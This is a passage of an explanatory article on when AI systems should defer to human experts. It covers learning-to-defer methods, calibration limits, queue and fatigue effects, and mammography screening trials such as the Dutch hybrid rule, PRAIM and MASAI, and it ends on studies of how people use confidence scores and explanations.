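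A specialist's error rate also differs from case to case. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a model that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment. A rule based on the model's uncertainty would send these patients to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the patients would be better off with the model's uncertain answer. Madras and colleagues propose "learning to defer", in which the system learns from data whether the model or the specialist is likely to do better on each case. They prove that the older approach is equivalent to learning to defer when the specialist's expected loss is the same for every case. They also point out that if a doctor's decisions are biased against some group, a less biased model should refer fewer of that group's cases.

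Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derive the best rule when all mistakes cost the same and reviews are free:

refer when P(specialist is right | this case) ≥ P(model is right | this case)

If the model is 70 percent confident about a scan and the radiologist reads 60 percent of similar scans correctly, the clinic should keep the model's answer. If the model is 90 percent confident about another scan and the radiologist reads 98 percent of similar scans correctly, the clinic should refer it to her. A rule that refers only scans with model confidence below 80 percent would wrongly refer the first scan and keep the model's answer for the second.

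Mozannar and Sontag train such a system by adding a "refer" output to the classifier's usual outputs. The training penalty pushes up the score of the true diagnosis on every case, and also pushes up the score of "refer" on cases the specialist got right. The system refers a new case when "refer" has the highest score.

Training both parts together lets the classifier focus on cases the specialist handles badly. In one example, the specialist is perfect on the larger of two groups of patients, and the model is too simple to fit both. The model fits neither group when trained on its own, but when trained with the specialist it fits the smaller group and refers the larger one. However, such a model would do badly on the larger group if the specialist were away.

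The method needs the case, the true answer and the specialist's answer for every training example. Hospitals seldom have all three. A radiologist's opinion exists only for scans she read, and the truth may be known only for patients who had a biopsy. If she could see the model's answer while reading the scans, the records would also not show how well she does without it. Madras and colleagues suggest pooling answers from many decision-makers, since people tend to make similar mistakes, but a pooled average could hide the weaknesses of a clinic's only specialist.

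Nalisnick and colleagues showed that even plentiful data can't reveal the value of information that only the specialist sees. They add that a rule detailed enough to track all of the specialist's skill might make her unnecessary.

When several specialists are available, the system should send the case to the one most likely to be right, provided she is more likely to be right than the model. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, find that common training methods handle this badly because diagnoses and specialists compete for the same scores. Some methods reward every specialist who got a case right, so adding specialists who are nearly identical can distort the training of the classifier. Another rewards only the top-scoring specialist, which can lower the score of a specialist in rare conditions until she receives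 no cases. Montreuil and colleagues avoid both problems by giving each specialist a separate output.

### Why calibration is not enough

If the model and the doctor are both calibrated, a clinic without such records might follow whichever is more confident about each patient. The table shows how this shortcut can fail in a group of 200 patients.

| Model's probability | Doctor's probability | Patients | Patients with the disease |
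|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 90 | 90 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 90 | 40 |

The model and the doctor are both perfectly calibrated. The model gives 100 patients a 0.9 probability of having the disease, and 90 of them have it. It gives another 100 a probability of 0.4, and 40 of them have it. The same is true of the doctor. Each alone is correct for 150 of the 200 patients, or 75 percent. They disagree about 20 patients, none of whom has the disease. The clinic diagnoses the disease in all 20 because 0.9 is the more confident figure, and its accuracy falls to 70 percent, lower than the model's or the doctor's. Averaging the two probabilities gives 0.65 in these cases and leads to the same 20 mistakes.

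*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that no fixed rule for combining the probabilities avoids this problem. Unless the rule essentially always follows the same party, it does worse in some situation than the less accurate of the two. This happens because calibration describes each party's predictions separately. The model is right about 90 percent of the patients to whom it gives 0.9, but wrong about all the patients in that group to whom the doctor gives 0.4.

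The theorem allows one exception, when a calibrated party gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1. Nothing the other party knows could make that prediction wrong, so following it is always safe. Peng and colleagues suggest letting one party decide and the other override only obvious mistakes. But a probability of 0.99 doesn't meet the exception, and few doctors or models could justify a higher one. Chow's rule also avoids the problem if the specialist is never wrong.

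The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that a given clinic's rule will fail. It does show that the clinic would need to know what disagreement between the model and the doctor indicates. In this example, records of both predictions and the outcome for the same patients would reveal that disagreement indicates no disease. A clinic that diagnosed the disease only when both gave 0.9 would be correct for 160 of the 200 patients, or 80 percent, which is more than the model or the doctor alone.

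Better calibration can even make combined human and model predictions worse. Nalisnick and colleagues combined an image classifier's predictions with human labels, using a method that assumes the two make errors independently. When they varied the classifier's calibration, the best-calibrated version never gave the best combined predictions. The human labels and the classifier's predictions were based on the same pictures, so the method counted the same evidence twice.

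### Long queues and tired specialists

The price of a review also depends on how many cases are already waiting. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) treats referrals as a queue, which remains manageable only if

cases per day × share referred < number of specialists × reviews each can do per day

If a clinic takes 200 scans a day and refers 20 percent to its radiologists, they receive 40. Two radiologists who can each review 25 a day will keep up. If a new scanner raises the share to 30 percent, they receive 60 a day and the backlog grows by 10 a day. The paper's remedy is to raise the error rate that the prediction sets allow until the referrals fit. The promised coverage might then fall from 90 to 85 percent, so patients scanned in a busy month would get a weaker guarantee than those scanned in a quiet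 one.

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, add the cost of waiting to the cost of the review. In their main experiments, a language model answers one question per round. A wrong answer costs 1, a review costs 0.25, and each waiting question costs 0.03 per round. The experts have a 35 percent chance of finishing a question in any round. By their formulas, the best policy in the last round depends on the queue as follows:

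| Questions already waiting | Refer if the model's chance of being right is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 69% |
| 3 | 44% |
| 7 | 9% |

When seven questions are waiting, the experts are too busy to take another, so the user gets an answer that is probably wrong. That may be acceptable for customer support, but at a clinic a patient's chance of a review would depend on who came in before her. It would be better to hire another radiologist or accept fewer patients.

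Whoever sets the policy also needs to know how often the model is right at each level of confidence. Saketos and colleagues measured confidence by generating 20 answers and counting how many agreed. On medical exam questions, the count was nearly useless unless all 20 agreed, and even then the larger of the two main models was right only 79 percent of the time and the smaller one 68 percent.

A system can learn these rates while it runs, but it receives the true answer only for the questions it refers, and only after they have waited in the queue. If a few lucky early answers make some confidence level look reliable, the system stops referring those questions and so gets no more answers that could correct the estimate. Saketos and colleagues guard against this by using a deliberately low estimate of accuracy, which rises as reviews come in. On medical questions, a policy that treated the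 model's stated confidence as its actual accuracy had 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as their best method. On maths questions, where confidence was more informative, that policy was often competitive. The study assumes that experts are always right, so its results don't cover specialists who make mistakes under pressure.

Review time matters too, because every extra minute makes other tasks wait. *Queue & AI* (2026) calculates when an AI's draft is worth checking despite this delay. The reviewer should check a draft only if its risk of error exceeds a threshold that depends on how congested the queue is.

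Specialists also get tired. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity (the share of healthy women they correctly cleared) was 83 percent in the early morning and 72 percent in the late morning. At the costs used above, this drop would narrow the range of probabilities at which a case is worth referring from about 0.033–0.40 to about 0.039–0.30, for a radiologist who missed no disease.

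Mou and colleagues let the referral rule depend on the time and on the specialist's recent record. On chest X-rays, the whole system reached an AUROC of 0.837, compared with 0.792 for learning to defer that ignored time. In a version based on emergency work, the figures were 0.807 and 0.774. However, the radiologist was simulated, with accuracy based on a published study of fatigue. The researchers exaggerated the fatigue effect to make the methods easier to tell apart, and the simulated accuracy did not depend on how hard each scan was.

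They also replayed real people's answers in an image-labelling task. Accuracy rose by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points for three annotators, though the smallest gain could have been due to chance. In simulations of the same task, most of the gain came from knowing the usual pattern of fatigue, and removing all feedback on the annotator's recent answers lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points. A hospital could probably get some of the benefit by scheduling difficult scans for the early morning.

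Mou and colleagues acknowledge a risk in giving a tired specialist fewer cases, which is that the model decides more cases by itself and its errors receive less scrutiny. If the system rarely refers cases to her, it also can't detect when she has recovered. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) combines the problems of learning each person's skill during operation and keeping to long-run limits on their workload.

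### Whether an opinion would change the decision

A specialist may know things that the model doesn't and still not affect what happens to the patient. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, propose a measure, boundary regret, that counts her opinion only if it would change the best action:

boundary regret = value of the best action, given her opinion − value of the model's original action, given her opinion

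The patient in the earlier example has a 0.60 probability of disease, and the clinic assigns a loss of 20 to a missed disease and 1 to a false alarm, so it would treat her. Suppose a radiologist's reading is equally likely to raise the probability to 0.9 or lower it to 0.3. The clinic would treat her either way, because even at 0.3 the expected loss is 0.70 for treating her and 6 for clearing her. Her boundary regret is therefore 0, even though the reading would substantially change her estimated probability of disease.

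The clinic would clear the patient at her current probability of 0.03. Suppose a reading has a 10 percent chance of raising that probability to 0.21 and a 90 percent chance of lowering it to 0.01. At 0.21, the expected loss is 4.20 if the clinic clears her and 0.79 if it treats her, so it would treat her and reduce the expected loss by 3.41. At 0.01, it would still clear her, so the reading would not reduce the expected loss. Her expected boundary regret is 0.1 × 3.41 = 0.341.

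Comparing the expected cost with and without the reading gives the same answer:

0.60 − (0.1 × 0.79 + 0.9 × 0.20) = 0.341

Shah and colleagues prove that this always holds, so the value of consulting the specialist equals the expected boundary regret. The updated probability, averaged over everything the specialist might say, equals the original, so the expected cost of any fixed action stays the same and any saving must come from changing the action. The result is a form of a classical theorem about the value of information, and they turn it into a score for each case and each reader. At a price of 0.5, this radiologist would not be worth consulting about the patient at 0.03, whereas a perfect specialist would save the full 0.60.

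The researchers tested the score on 500 chest radiographs that five board-certified radiologists had read for five conditions, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lung. For each of the 25 reader-condition pairs, the majority view of the other four radiologists counted as the correct answer. The researchers used 30 percent of the images to calibrate an existing X-ray model and the rest to test the methods, letting each method choose which images the radiologist would review.

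The comparison included three simpler ways to choose cases. Margin picks the cases closest to the probability at which the best action changes, so it accounts for the rewards for correct answers but not for the radiologist. Entropy accounts for neither, and the third method chooses at random. The table gives the average gain in reward per image over no review, when a correct answer earns the rewards shown and a wrong one earns nothing.

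| Rewards for correct answers | Share reviewed | Boundary regret | Margin | Entropy | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease 1, no disease 1 | 5% | 0.0459 | 0.0395 | 0.0395 | 0.0184 |
| Disease 1, no disease 1 | 10% | 0.0883 | 0.0743 | 0.0743 | 0.0392 |
| Disease 5, no disease 1 | 5% | 0.0514 | 0.0490 | 0.0429 | 0.0313 |
| Disease 5, no disease 1 | 10% | 0.0999 | 0.0965 | 0.0768 | 0.0534 |

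With equal rewards, margin and entropy choose the same images, because both select those with probabilities closest to 0.5. Boundary regret did better than margin for 20 of the 25 pairs at the 5 percent budget and for 24 at the 10 percent budget. When the reward for detecting disease was five times as large, boundary regret tied with margin for 22 pairs at both budgets. In that setting, most of the improvement over entropy came from accounting for the unequal rewards, and modelling the radiologist added little.

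In a third setting, correctly clearing a patient earned 5 and detecting disease earned 1. No method then gained more than about 0.003 at either budget. The radiologists knew as much as before, but their knowledge had almost no effect on the best action, which changed only at a disease probability of 5/6. The model rarely gave probabilities near that point, and for 18 of the 25 pairs, no reading would have changed the action on any image.

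The large gains with equal rewards partly reflect a weak model. Each randomly chosen review added nearly 0.4 correct answers on average, so the model must have been wrong in nearly 40 percent of cases or more. When Shah and colleagues repeated their analysis with highly accurate classifiers of everyday images, boundary regret was zero for about 95 percent of the cases where people disagreed most with the classifier. A hospital with a good model should expect smaller gains from any method of choosing cases for review.

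The ranking of the methods was also less stable than the table shows. Across six versions of the X-ray model and eight radiologists, the advantage of boundary regret over margin almost vanished at the 5 percent budget with equal rewards (0.0407 compared with 0.0403). With disease worth 5, the advantage grew (0.0429 compared with 0.0350), and entropy did slightly better than margin. A simple version of learning to defer, trained on 280 images, did worse than random choice at the 5 percent budget with equal rewards. A version built on a small decision tree reached 0.0398, so the result depended heavily on the choice of program when there was so little data.

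Boundary regret relies on estimates of what the radiologist will say and how much to trust her. In simulations with sound estimates, it never gave a positive value to a case whose true value was zero. When the researchers distorted one of the probabilities by 1 on the log-odds scale, it gave a positive value to 23 to 51 percent of these zero-value cases in the conditions that the distortion affected.

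Assigning the wrong values to correct answers changes who gets a review even more. Shah and colleagues ranked the images as if both correct answers were worth 1, then scored the results with a correct disease diagnosis worth 5. At budgets up to 20 percent, none of the images chosen this way were among those chosen using the right values. At the 10 percent budget, the mistake lost 0.03 of a possible gain of about 0.10. Someone at the hospital therefore has to decide how much worse a missed disease is than a false alarm, and patients and managers may not agree on the figure.

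A rule that reserves human review for cases where it would change the decision takes it away from everyone else. Shah and colleagues recommend checking which groups of patients lose access. An institution could also misuse referral to delay or deny service to some people. An audit would reveal this if the model's stated confidence for those people was well below its actual accuracy, beyond a small tolerance. *Confidential Guardian* (2025) suggests allowing a calibration error of 0.01 to 0.03.

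## Uncertainty-based referral in cancer screening

In breast cancer screening, researchers can track cases under a referral rule from the first score to the final diagnosis. Large programmes take hundreds of thousands of mammograms (breast X-rays) a year, and follow-up eventually shows which women had cancer.

In much of Europe, two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If either suspects cancer, a further discussion determines whether the woman is recalled for more tests. The readers typically detect cancer in six or seven of every 1,000 women screened. A few others have an interval cancer, which is found after a clear mammogram and before the next screening is due. Radiologists are in short supply, so screening programmes want to know which exams need two readers and which might need only one or none.

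### A Dutch test on past mammograms

In August 2025, Sarah Verboom of Radboud University Medical Center and her colleagues published *AI Should Read Mammograms Only When Confident* in *Radiology*. The study used 41,469 exams of 15,522 women in Utrecht between 2003 and 2018, according to *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the journal's publisher, RSNA. Radiologists had found 332 cancers at screening, and another 34 women had interval cancers.

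The AI first marked suspicious regions in each mammogram. A neural network then estimated the probability that each region was malignant, and a last step combined the regions into an exam score from 1 to 100. Verboom's team added an uncertainty estimate for the network's step and used it in a rule with two cutoffs:

- If the uncertainty is above its cutoff, two radiologists read the exam as usual, whatever the score.
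- If the uncertainty is below its cutoff, the exam score alone decides whether to recall the woman, and no radiologist looks.

The team compared eight uncertainty measures, which used either the network's direct output or repeated runs with Monte Carlo dropout, and covered either the most suspicious region or all regions. The team used data from half of the women to look for cutoffs that sent as few exams as possible to radiologists without finding fewer cancers or recalling more women than double reading. They then tested the cutoffs on the other half. Three measures gave a workable split, and the best was the entropy of the average probability for the most suspicious region. In AJMC's interview *Uncertainty Metrics in AI-Assisted Mammograms Screenings* (2025), Verboom said the team had expected measures covering every region to do better.

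| Strategy | Exams radiologists read | Recalls per 1,000 | Cancers found per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double reading of everything | 100% | 23.9 | 6.7 |
| Double reading of uncertain exams, AI alone for the rest | 61.9% | 23.6 | 6.6 |
| Double reading of exams with the highest scores | 91.1% | about the same | about the same |
| AI alone for everything | 0% | 52.8 | about the same |

Some news reports misstated these rates per 1,000 as percentages. Allegretto, in *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, gives a recall rate of 23.6% and a detection rate of 6.6%, and Hall (2025), in *Reducing Mammography Workload by Nearly 40 Percent?*, makes the same mistake. The programme would have recalled about one woman in 42.

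The AI read exams more accurately when the uncertainty estimate marked them as certain. The AUROC, which here measures how well the exam score ranks exams with cancer above exams without it, was 0.96 for certain exams and 0.87 for uncertain ones. An earlier pilot study, *Estimating deep learning model uncertainty of breast lesion classification* (Verboom, Kroes and colleagues, 2024), had a similar result. With the share of false alarms held at the radiologists' level, the network caught 92 percent of malignant regions overall and about 97 percent in the half where it was most certain.

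In the 2025 study, the AI caught 85.4 percent of the cancers among exams classed as certain, compared with 88.9 percent for double reading. That group contained fewer than 80 cancers, so the gap is about three women and could easily be due to chance. But the test was also too small to rule out a real gap of that size, which would affect many women in a national programme.

### Three cancers

The team published mammograms from three women with cancer whom the AI would not have recalled if it had read every exam alone.

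| Age | Exam score (1–100) | Uncertainty | Result under the hybrid rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67 | 40 | 0.86 | uncertain, so two radiologists read the exam |
| 63 | 44 | 0.98 | uncertain, so two radiologists read the exam |
| 52 | 30 | 0.57 | certain, so nobody reads the exam |

The rule would have protected the first two women from the AI's mistake. Both original radiologists had found each of these exams suspicious or incomplete enough to want more tests. The third woman's cancer was the only one in the test half that radiologists had found at screening but the hybrid rule would have missed. The first radiologist had scored her breast as clear and the second as suspicious, and she was recalled only after a further opinion. She had ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), an early cancer that has not spread beyond the milk ducts. It showed up as specks of calcium.

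Her case is a confident error. For a yes-or-no prediction, an entropy of 0.57 bits corresponds to a probability of about 13 percent, and the other two values correspond to about 28 and 42 percent. "Certain" meant only that the uncertainty fell below a cutoff somewhere between 0.57 and 0.86. The team had chosen that cutoff to save as much reading as possible. If the 13 percent were well calibrated, a clinic that weighted a missed disease at 20 and a review at 0.5 would have sent her to a radiologist.

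One such miss among nearly 8,000 exams the AI was certain about is a good result, but it is easier to achieve in screening because cancer is rare. More than 99 percent of the women had no cancer, so an AI that confidently clears exams will nearly always be right. *AI enhanced diagnostic accuracy and workload reduction in hepatocellular carcinoma screening* (Lu, She and colleagues, 2025) tested AI on liver ultrasound images, more than half of which showed a malignant tumour. The AI was wrong on 10.3 percent of the images where its entropy was below 0.1 bits, which means a confidence of at least 98.7 percent. Those 246 errors were half of all its errors in classifying lesions, and a rule that referred only uncertain images would not have referred any of them.

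### Dense breasts, and recalls without a radiologist

Younger women with dense breasts were more likely to get an uncertain result. Dense tissue and tumours both look white on a mammogram. Under the hybrid rule, two radiologists would still read these women's exams, while the AI alone would read more of the older women's. That is a sensible use of radiologists if they read the uncertain exams better than the AI does, as they did in the Dutch data. But Verboom told Allegretto that radiologists also made more mistakes on those exams than on others. Some of the uncertainty is probably aleatoric, so an ultrasound or MRI scan might help these women more.

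The AI would also have made 19 percent of the recalls without a radiologist. Verboom clarified to AJMC that this was a share of the usual number of recalls, not an increase. Most of these recalls were probably right, because the AI would have recalled about 12 women per 1,000 exams classed as certain, and about 10 per 1,000 in that group had cancer, few of whom the AI missed.

The women being screened may still object. In *Are women ready for AI to read their mammograms?*, Ridley describes a Dutch survey of more than 900 women, over 75 percent of whom disapproved of AI reading mammograms without a radiologist. Verboom worries that nobody could explain to a woman why she had been recalled.

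Her team therefore suggests a variant, quoted in AJMC, in which the AI decides alone only when the score is low and the certainty is high. The AI recalls between four and five exams per 1,000 on its own, so having radiologists read these too would raise the share they read only from 61.9 to about 62.4 percent. The variant would not have helped the 52-year-old woman, because her score was low.

### Sorting by risk and sorting by uncertainty

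Many cancer screening studies use AI to decide who reads each exam, but most sort exams by estimated risk rather than uncertainty. Uncertainty is lowest at both ends of the risk scale and highest in the middle. The two methods therefore differ most on exams that almost certainly show cancer, which rank high on risk but low on uncertainty.

| Probability of cancer | Sorting by risk | Sorting by uncertainty |
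|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | fewest readers | AI alone, no recall |
| 0.45 | depends on the cutoff | two radiologists |
| 0.95 | most readers | AI alone, recall |

*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) proposed decision referral, the scheme that Verboom's team later developed. The AI handles the exams it is certain about, whether normal or suspicious, and refers the rest to a radiologist. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026), a review of 13 studies, reports that Leibig's team simulated this on 82,851 past German exams, and that recalls fell from 9.3 to 8.5 percent while detection rose from 29.4 to 30.3 cancers per 1,000. Detection rates that high show that the data contained several times as many cancers as ordinary screening does. The simulation also compared the scheme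 with a single radiologist, although German programmes use two.

Leibig and colleagues describe their rule as based on uncertainty, and it works by applying a low and a high cutoff to the AI's score. The two descriptions are equivalent because, with one score and two possible answers, being certain means scoring near either end of the scale. CoDoC, another forerunner, is also based on uncertainty. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, a study of liver scans, describes CoDoC as using a predictive model's confidence scores to combine the strengths of AI and radiologists.

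When Verboom's team compared sorting by uncertainty with sorting by risk, uncertainty appeared to work much better, since sorting by risk required radiologists to read 91.1 percent of exams. The way the comparison was set up probably explains part of the gap. A program that only dismisses low-risk exams can't find cancers that radiologists missed, so every cancer it wrongly dismisses lowers the detection rate. The hybrid rule also recalls women on its own, so it can offset the cancers it misses by finding others.

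Sorting by risk saves far more reading if a programme will accept a few missed cancers. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a retrospective Norwegian study of 30,724 exams in which only those with a high AI risk score would go to a radiologist for a second reading. This would have cut human reading by about 70 percent and missed 2.7 percent of the cancers found at screening. The Dutch result is good evidence that an uncertainty estimate can pick out exams the AI reads well, but much weaker evidence that uncertainty is a better basis for sorting than risk.

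### PRAIM: labels and a safety net

Verboom's team used only old records, while the PRAIM study observed radiologists using AI in their daily work. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes the German study, which followed 461,818 women at 12 sites. The AI was a later version of the one Leibig's team had tested, and both Bunk and Leibig work for its maker, Vara.

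In PRAIM, the AI sorted exams by estimated risk and tagged the least suspicious 57 percent as "normal", but radiologists still read them. If a radiologist judged an exam clear that the AI had rated highly suspicious, a safety-net alert marked the suspicious region and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. Exams in between got no label. Eisemann and colleagues describe this as decision referral, but the AI never made a decision alone.

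Screening detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6 percent (95 percent confidence interval 5.7 to 30.8). The recall rate was slightly lower with AI, at 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3. More than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), some of which would never have caused harm.

These figures are statistically adjusted because radiologists chose for each exam whether to use the AI, and the AI group contained more exams tagged normal. In the raw data, recalls were higher with AI (44.5 compared with 38.4 per 1,000) and the difference in detection was smaller (6.4 compared with 6.0 per 1,000). Eisemann and colleagues checked the adjustment with a placebo analysis, which found almost no effect where there should have been none, but a randomised trial would be more convincing.

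The safety net raised 2,233 alerts. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of them, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, about an eighth of all the cancers in the AI group. The alerts were able to catch human errors because radiologists had to give an opinion before seeing the AI's assessment.

PRAIM's normal tags separated exams by cancer rate far more than the Dutch AI's uncertainty labels did. In PRAIM's AI group, radiologists found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 exams tagged normal and 15.7 per 1,000 among the rest. In the Dutch study, the rates were 9.8 per 1,000 for exams the AI called certain and 8.6 for those it called uncertain, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

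### MASAI: one reader or two

The Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading, also sorted exams by risk. As Sossavi and colleagues describe the procedure, the AI scored each exam from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the exams that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest. Radiologists could see the AI's marks on exams that scored 8 or higher.

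*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a trial of more than 105,900 women. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95 percent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20 percent higher with AI, and AI-supported screening narrowly met that standard because the upper end of the interval was 18 percent higher. The trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. Screening with AI found 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent for double reading without AI, and specificity was 98.5 percent in both groups.

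This is the strongest evidence from the three studies, because interval cancers show what screening missed. But the AI both sorted and marked exams in the AI group, and the trial can't separate the two effects. It also provides no evidence about uncertainty. If MASAI's AI had given the 52-year-old Dutch woman a low score, only one radiologist would have read her exam, and her diagnosis would have depended on which of the two radiologists read it.

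Risk scores can also guide follow-up after a negative mammogram. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports on the ScreenTrustMRI trial, in which AI identified women with negative mammograms who were at high risk of cancer. The rate of "early detection failure" among those who had an additional MRI scan was less than a fifth of the rate among those who did not.

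### What old mammograms cannot show

The radiologists in the Dutch data read the exams before the AI existed, so they did not know which ones it would be uncertain about. Knowing this might make a radiologist look more closely, or recall more women to be safe. Reading only difficult exams could also be slower and more tiring than reading the usual mixture.

PRAIM provides limited evidence on how AI tags affect radiologists. Among exams tagged normal, radiologists found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 when at least one of them used the AI viewer and 0.23 when neither did. Automation bias could explain the difference if the tag made radiologists less careful. But radiologists using AI recalled slightly more of these women (12.3 compared with 10.8 per 1,000), which would be unexpected if they were reading carelessly. The detection rates are based on only 20 and 25 cancers, and radiologists chose which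 exams to read with AI, so the cause of the difference remains unclear.

Simulations based on old records may also underestimate how often the AI's recalls would have been correct. Women whom only the AI would have recalled had no further tests at the time, so a simulation counts each of them as a false alarm unless a cancer appeared during follow-up.

The AI's performance is hardest to assess on exams that nobody reads. Verboom's team knew about the 52-year-old woman's cancer because two radiologists had read her mammogram. Under the hybrid rule, her tumour would have gone undetected until it caused symptoms or she was next screened. A random audit of 400 of the exams the AI had dismissed would have had about a 5 percent chance of including hers. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the exams tagged normal, detection would still have been 16.7 percent higher than without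 AI, and recalls 15 percent lower. But the calculation assumes that radiologists would have read the remaining exams the same way, and it can't include cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed. At least one radiologist read every exam in both PRAIM and MASAI, so neither study tested what happens when a programme leaves exams unread.

Simulations can also exaggerate the time saved. In PRAIM, radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on an exam tagged normal and 67 seconds on any other. Skipping the normal exams would have removed 59 percent of the exams in the AI group but only 46 percent of the reading time. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, estimate that radiologists at Norway's breast centres spend 9 percent of their working time reading screening mammograms. By that estimate, a 38 percent cut in reading would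 free between 3 and 4 percent of their time. They also calculate that if AI replaced one of the two readers but the recall rate rose from 3.2 to 5.5 percent, the additional appointments would take more time than the AI saved.

Larger prospective studies are under way or planned. England has begun a trial of AI-assisted screening that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). Verboom's team plans to test its hybrid rule on 84,000 women in the Netherlands. The Dutch study will need about two years of follow-up after the last mammogram to count the interval cancers among women whose exams no radiologist saw.

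## What people do when shown confidence, explanations or both

Under the Dutch screening rule, a program acts on the uncertainty estimate, and radiologists never need to see it. Many other systems show the estimate to the operator, who decides how to use it. This works only if operators check uncertain predictions more closely without accepting the others unchecked. Researchers have mostly tested this by giving people a model's advice with a confidence score, an explanation or both, and counting how often their final decisions are correct.

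### Two early comparisons

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), Zhang, Liao and Bellamy asked people to use eight facts, such as age and occupation, to guess whether someone in a US census had a high income. A model that was right in 75 percent of the cases advised them. People who saw the model's confidence score followed its advice more often when the score was high. Feature explanations did not help people tell the model's high-confidence predictions from its low-confidence ones.

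But the scores did not make people's decisions more accurate. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) attributes this to people struggling with the same cases as the model. Someone who rightly distrusts the model on a hard case still has to find a better answer.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, had people judge the tone of reviews and answer logic questions from the LSAT, the entrance exam for US law schools. The models were about as accurate as the participants, so each had a fair chance of making up for the other's mistakes. People who saw the model's answer with its confidence score were more accurate than either the people or the model alone. Adding explanations did not improve accuracy further, and it made people more likely to accept the model's answer whether it was right or wrong.

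Both experiments tested explanations mainly as a guide to reliability, which feature attributions do not measure. Many readers nonetheless concluded that a confidence score serves the same purpose as an explanation and is simpler to build.

### Adding explanations to confidence scores

Researchers at the University of Edinburgh repeated the income task in 2025 and also tested how well people understood the model. They report 120 participants in the abstract and 112 in the methods. The second figure is almost certainly right, because the breakdowns by sex and age both add up to 112.

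Each participant guessed whether a person earned more than $100,000 in today's money, said how sure they were, saw the model's advice and then gave a final answer. The researchers chose cases on which the model was right 75 percent of the time. The 16 main cases were split equally among four types, based on whether people tend to be sure or unsure about them and whether the model's confidence was high (above 80 percent) or low (below 65 percent).

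The first group saw only the model's prediction, and the second also saw its confidence score. The third saw both, plus the model's recall for each answer, which is the share of all high earners, or of all low earners, that it identifies correctly. The fourth saw all of this plus SHAP attributions, both for the case at hand and averaged over many cases.

People who saw the confidence score ended up more accurate than both their own first guesses and the model. People who saw only the prediction improved on their first guesses but did not clearly beat the model. The two groups with more information beat the model, but their improvement on their first guesses was too small to rule out chance, perhaps because their first guesses were better.

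Most of the improvement came when the person was unsure and the model's confidence was high. People who saw only the prediction improved on the same cases without knowing how confident the model was, so this pattern is not strong evidence for displaying confidence. Following the model when its confidence is high probably helps whether or not people can see the confidence.

When people were confident but the model's confidence was low, its advice made almost no difference. When both confidence levels were high, accuracy tended to fall, but the drop was statistically significant only in the group shown explanations. The researchers suspect that plausible explanations made people rely too much on the model, though the crowded screen may also have overloaded them.

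Extra information did not make people better at choosing when to change their minds either.

| What people saw | Switched when the model disagreed | Right after switching |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 50% | 70% |
| Prediction and confidence | 37% | 67% |
| The above and recall | 45% | 58% |
| The above and explanations | 34% | 59% |

The researchers did not test these differences for significance, and the groups were small.

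Explanations helped people understand the model. In a quiz at the end, 64 percent of the people who saw explanations identified the feature that mattered most for a particular person, and nobody in the other groups did. The group with explanations was also better at predicting the model's answer for a new person, and at saying which change to a person's details would alter it. But the groups did not differ significantly on the two questions about whether a given prediction was correct.

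People were poor judges of their own understanding. Those who saw only predictions rated their understanding about as highly as those who saw explanations, while those who saw confidence scores without explanations rated theirs lower.

Showing people the model's recall, the share of each income group it correctly identified, strongly affected which predictions they followed, possibly for the worse. When people were unsure and the model's confidence was high, those who saw only its confidence followed 60 percent of low-income predictions and 57 percent of high-income ones. Those who also saw that the model identified 91 percent of low earners, and far fewer high earners, followed 89 percent of low-income predictions and 41 percent of high-income ones. Recall does not measure how often a high-income prediction is right, so this change may have been a mistake, though the researchers regard it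 as sensible. A model that misses half of all high earners may still be right nearly every time it predicts a high income. The share of high-income predictions that turn out correct would have been more useful to these people.

### Pharmacists checking pills

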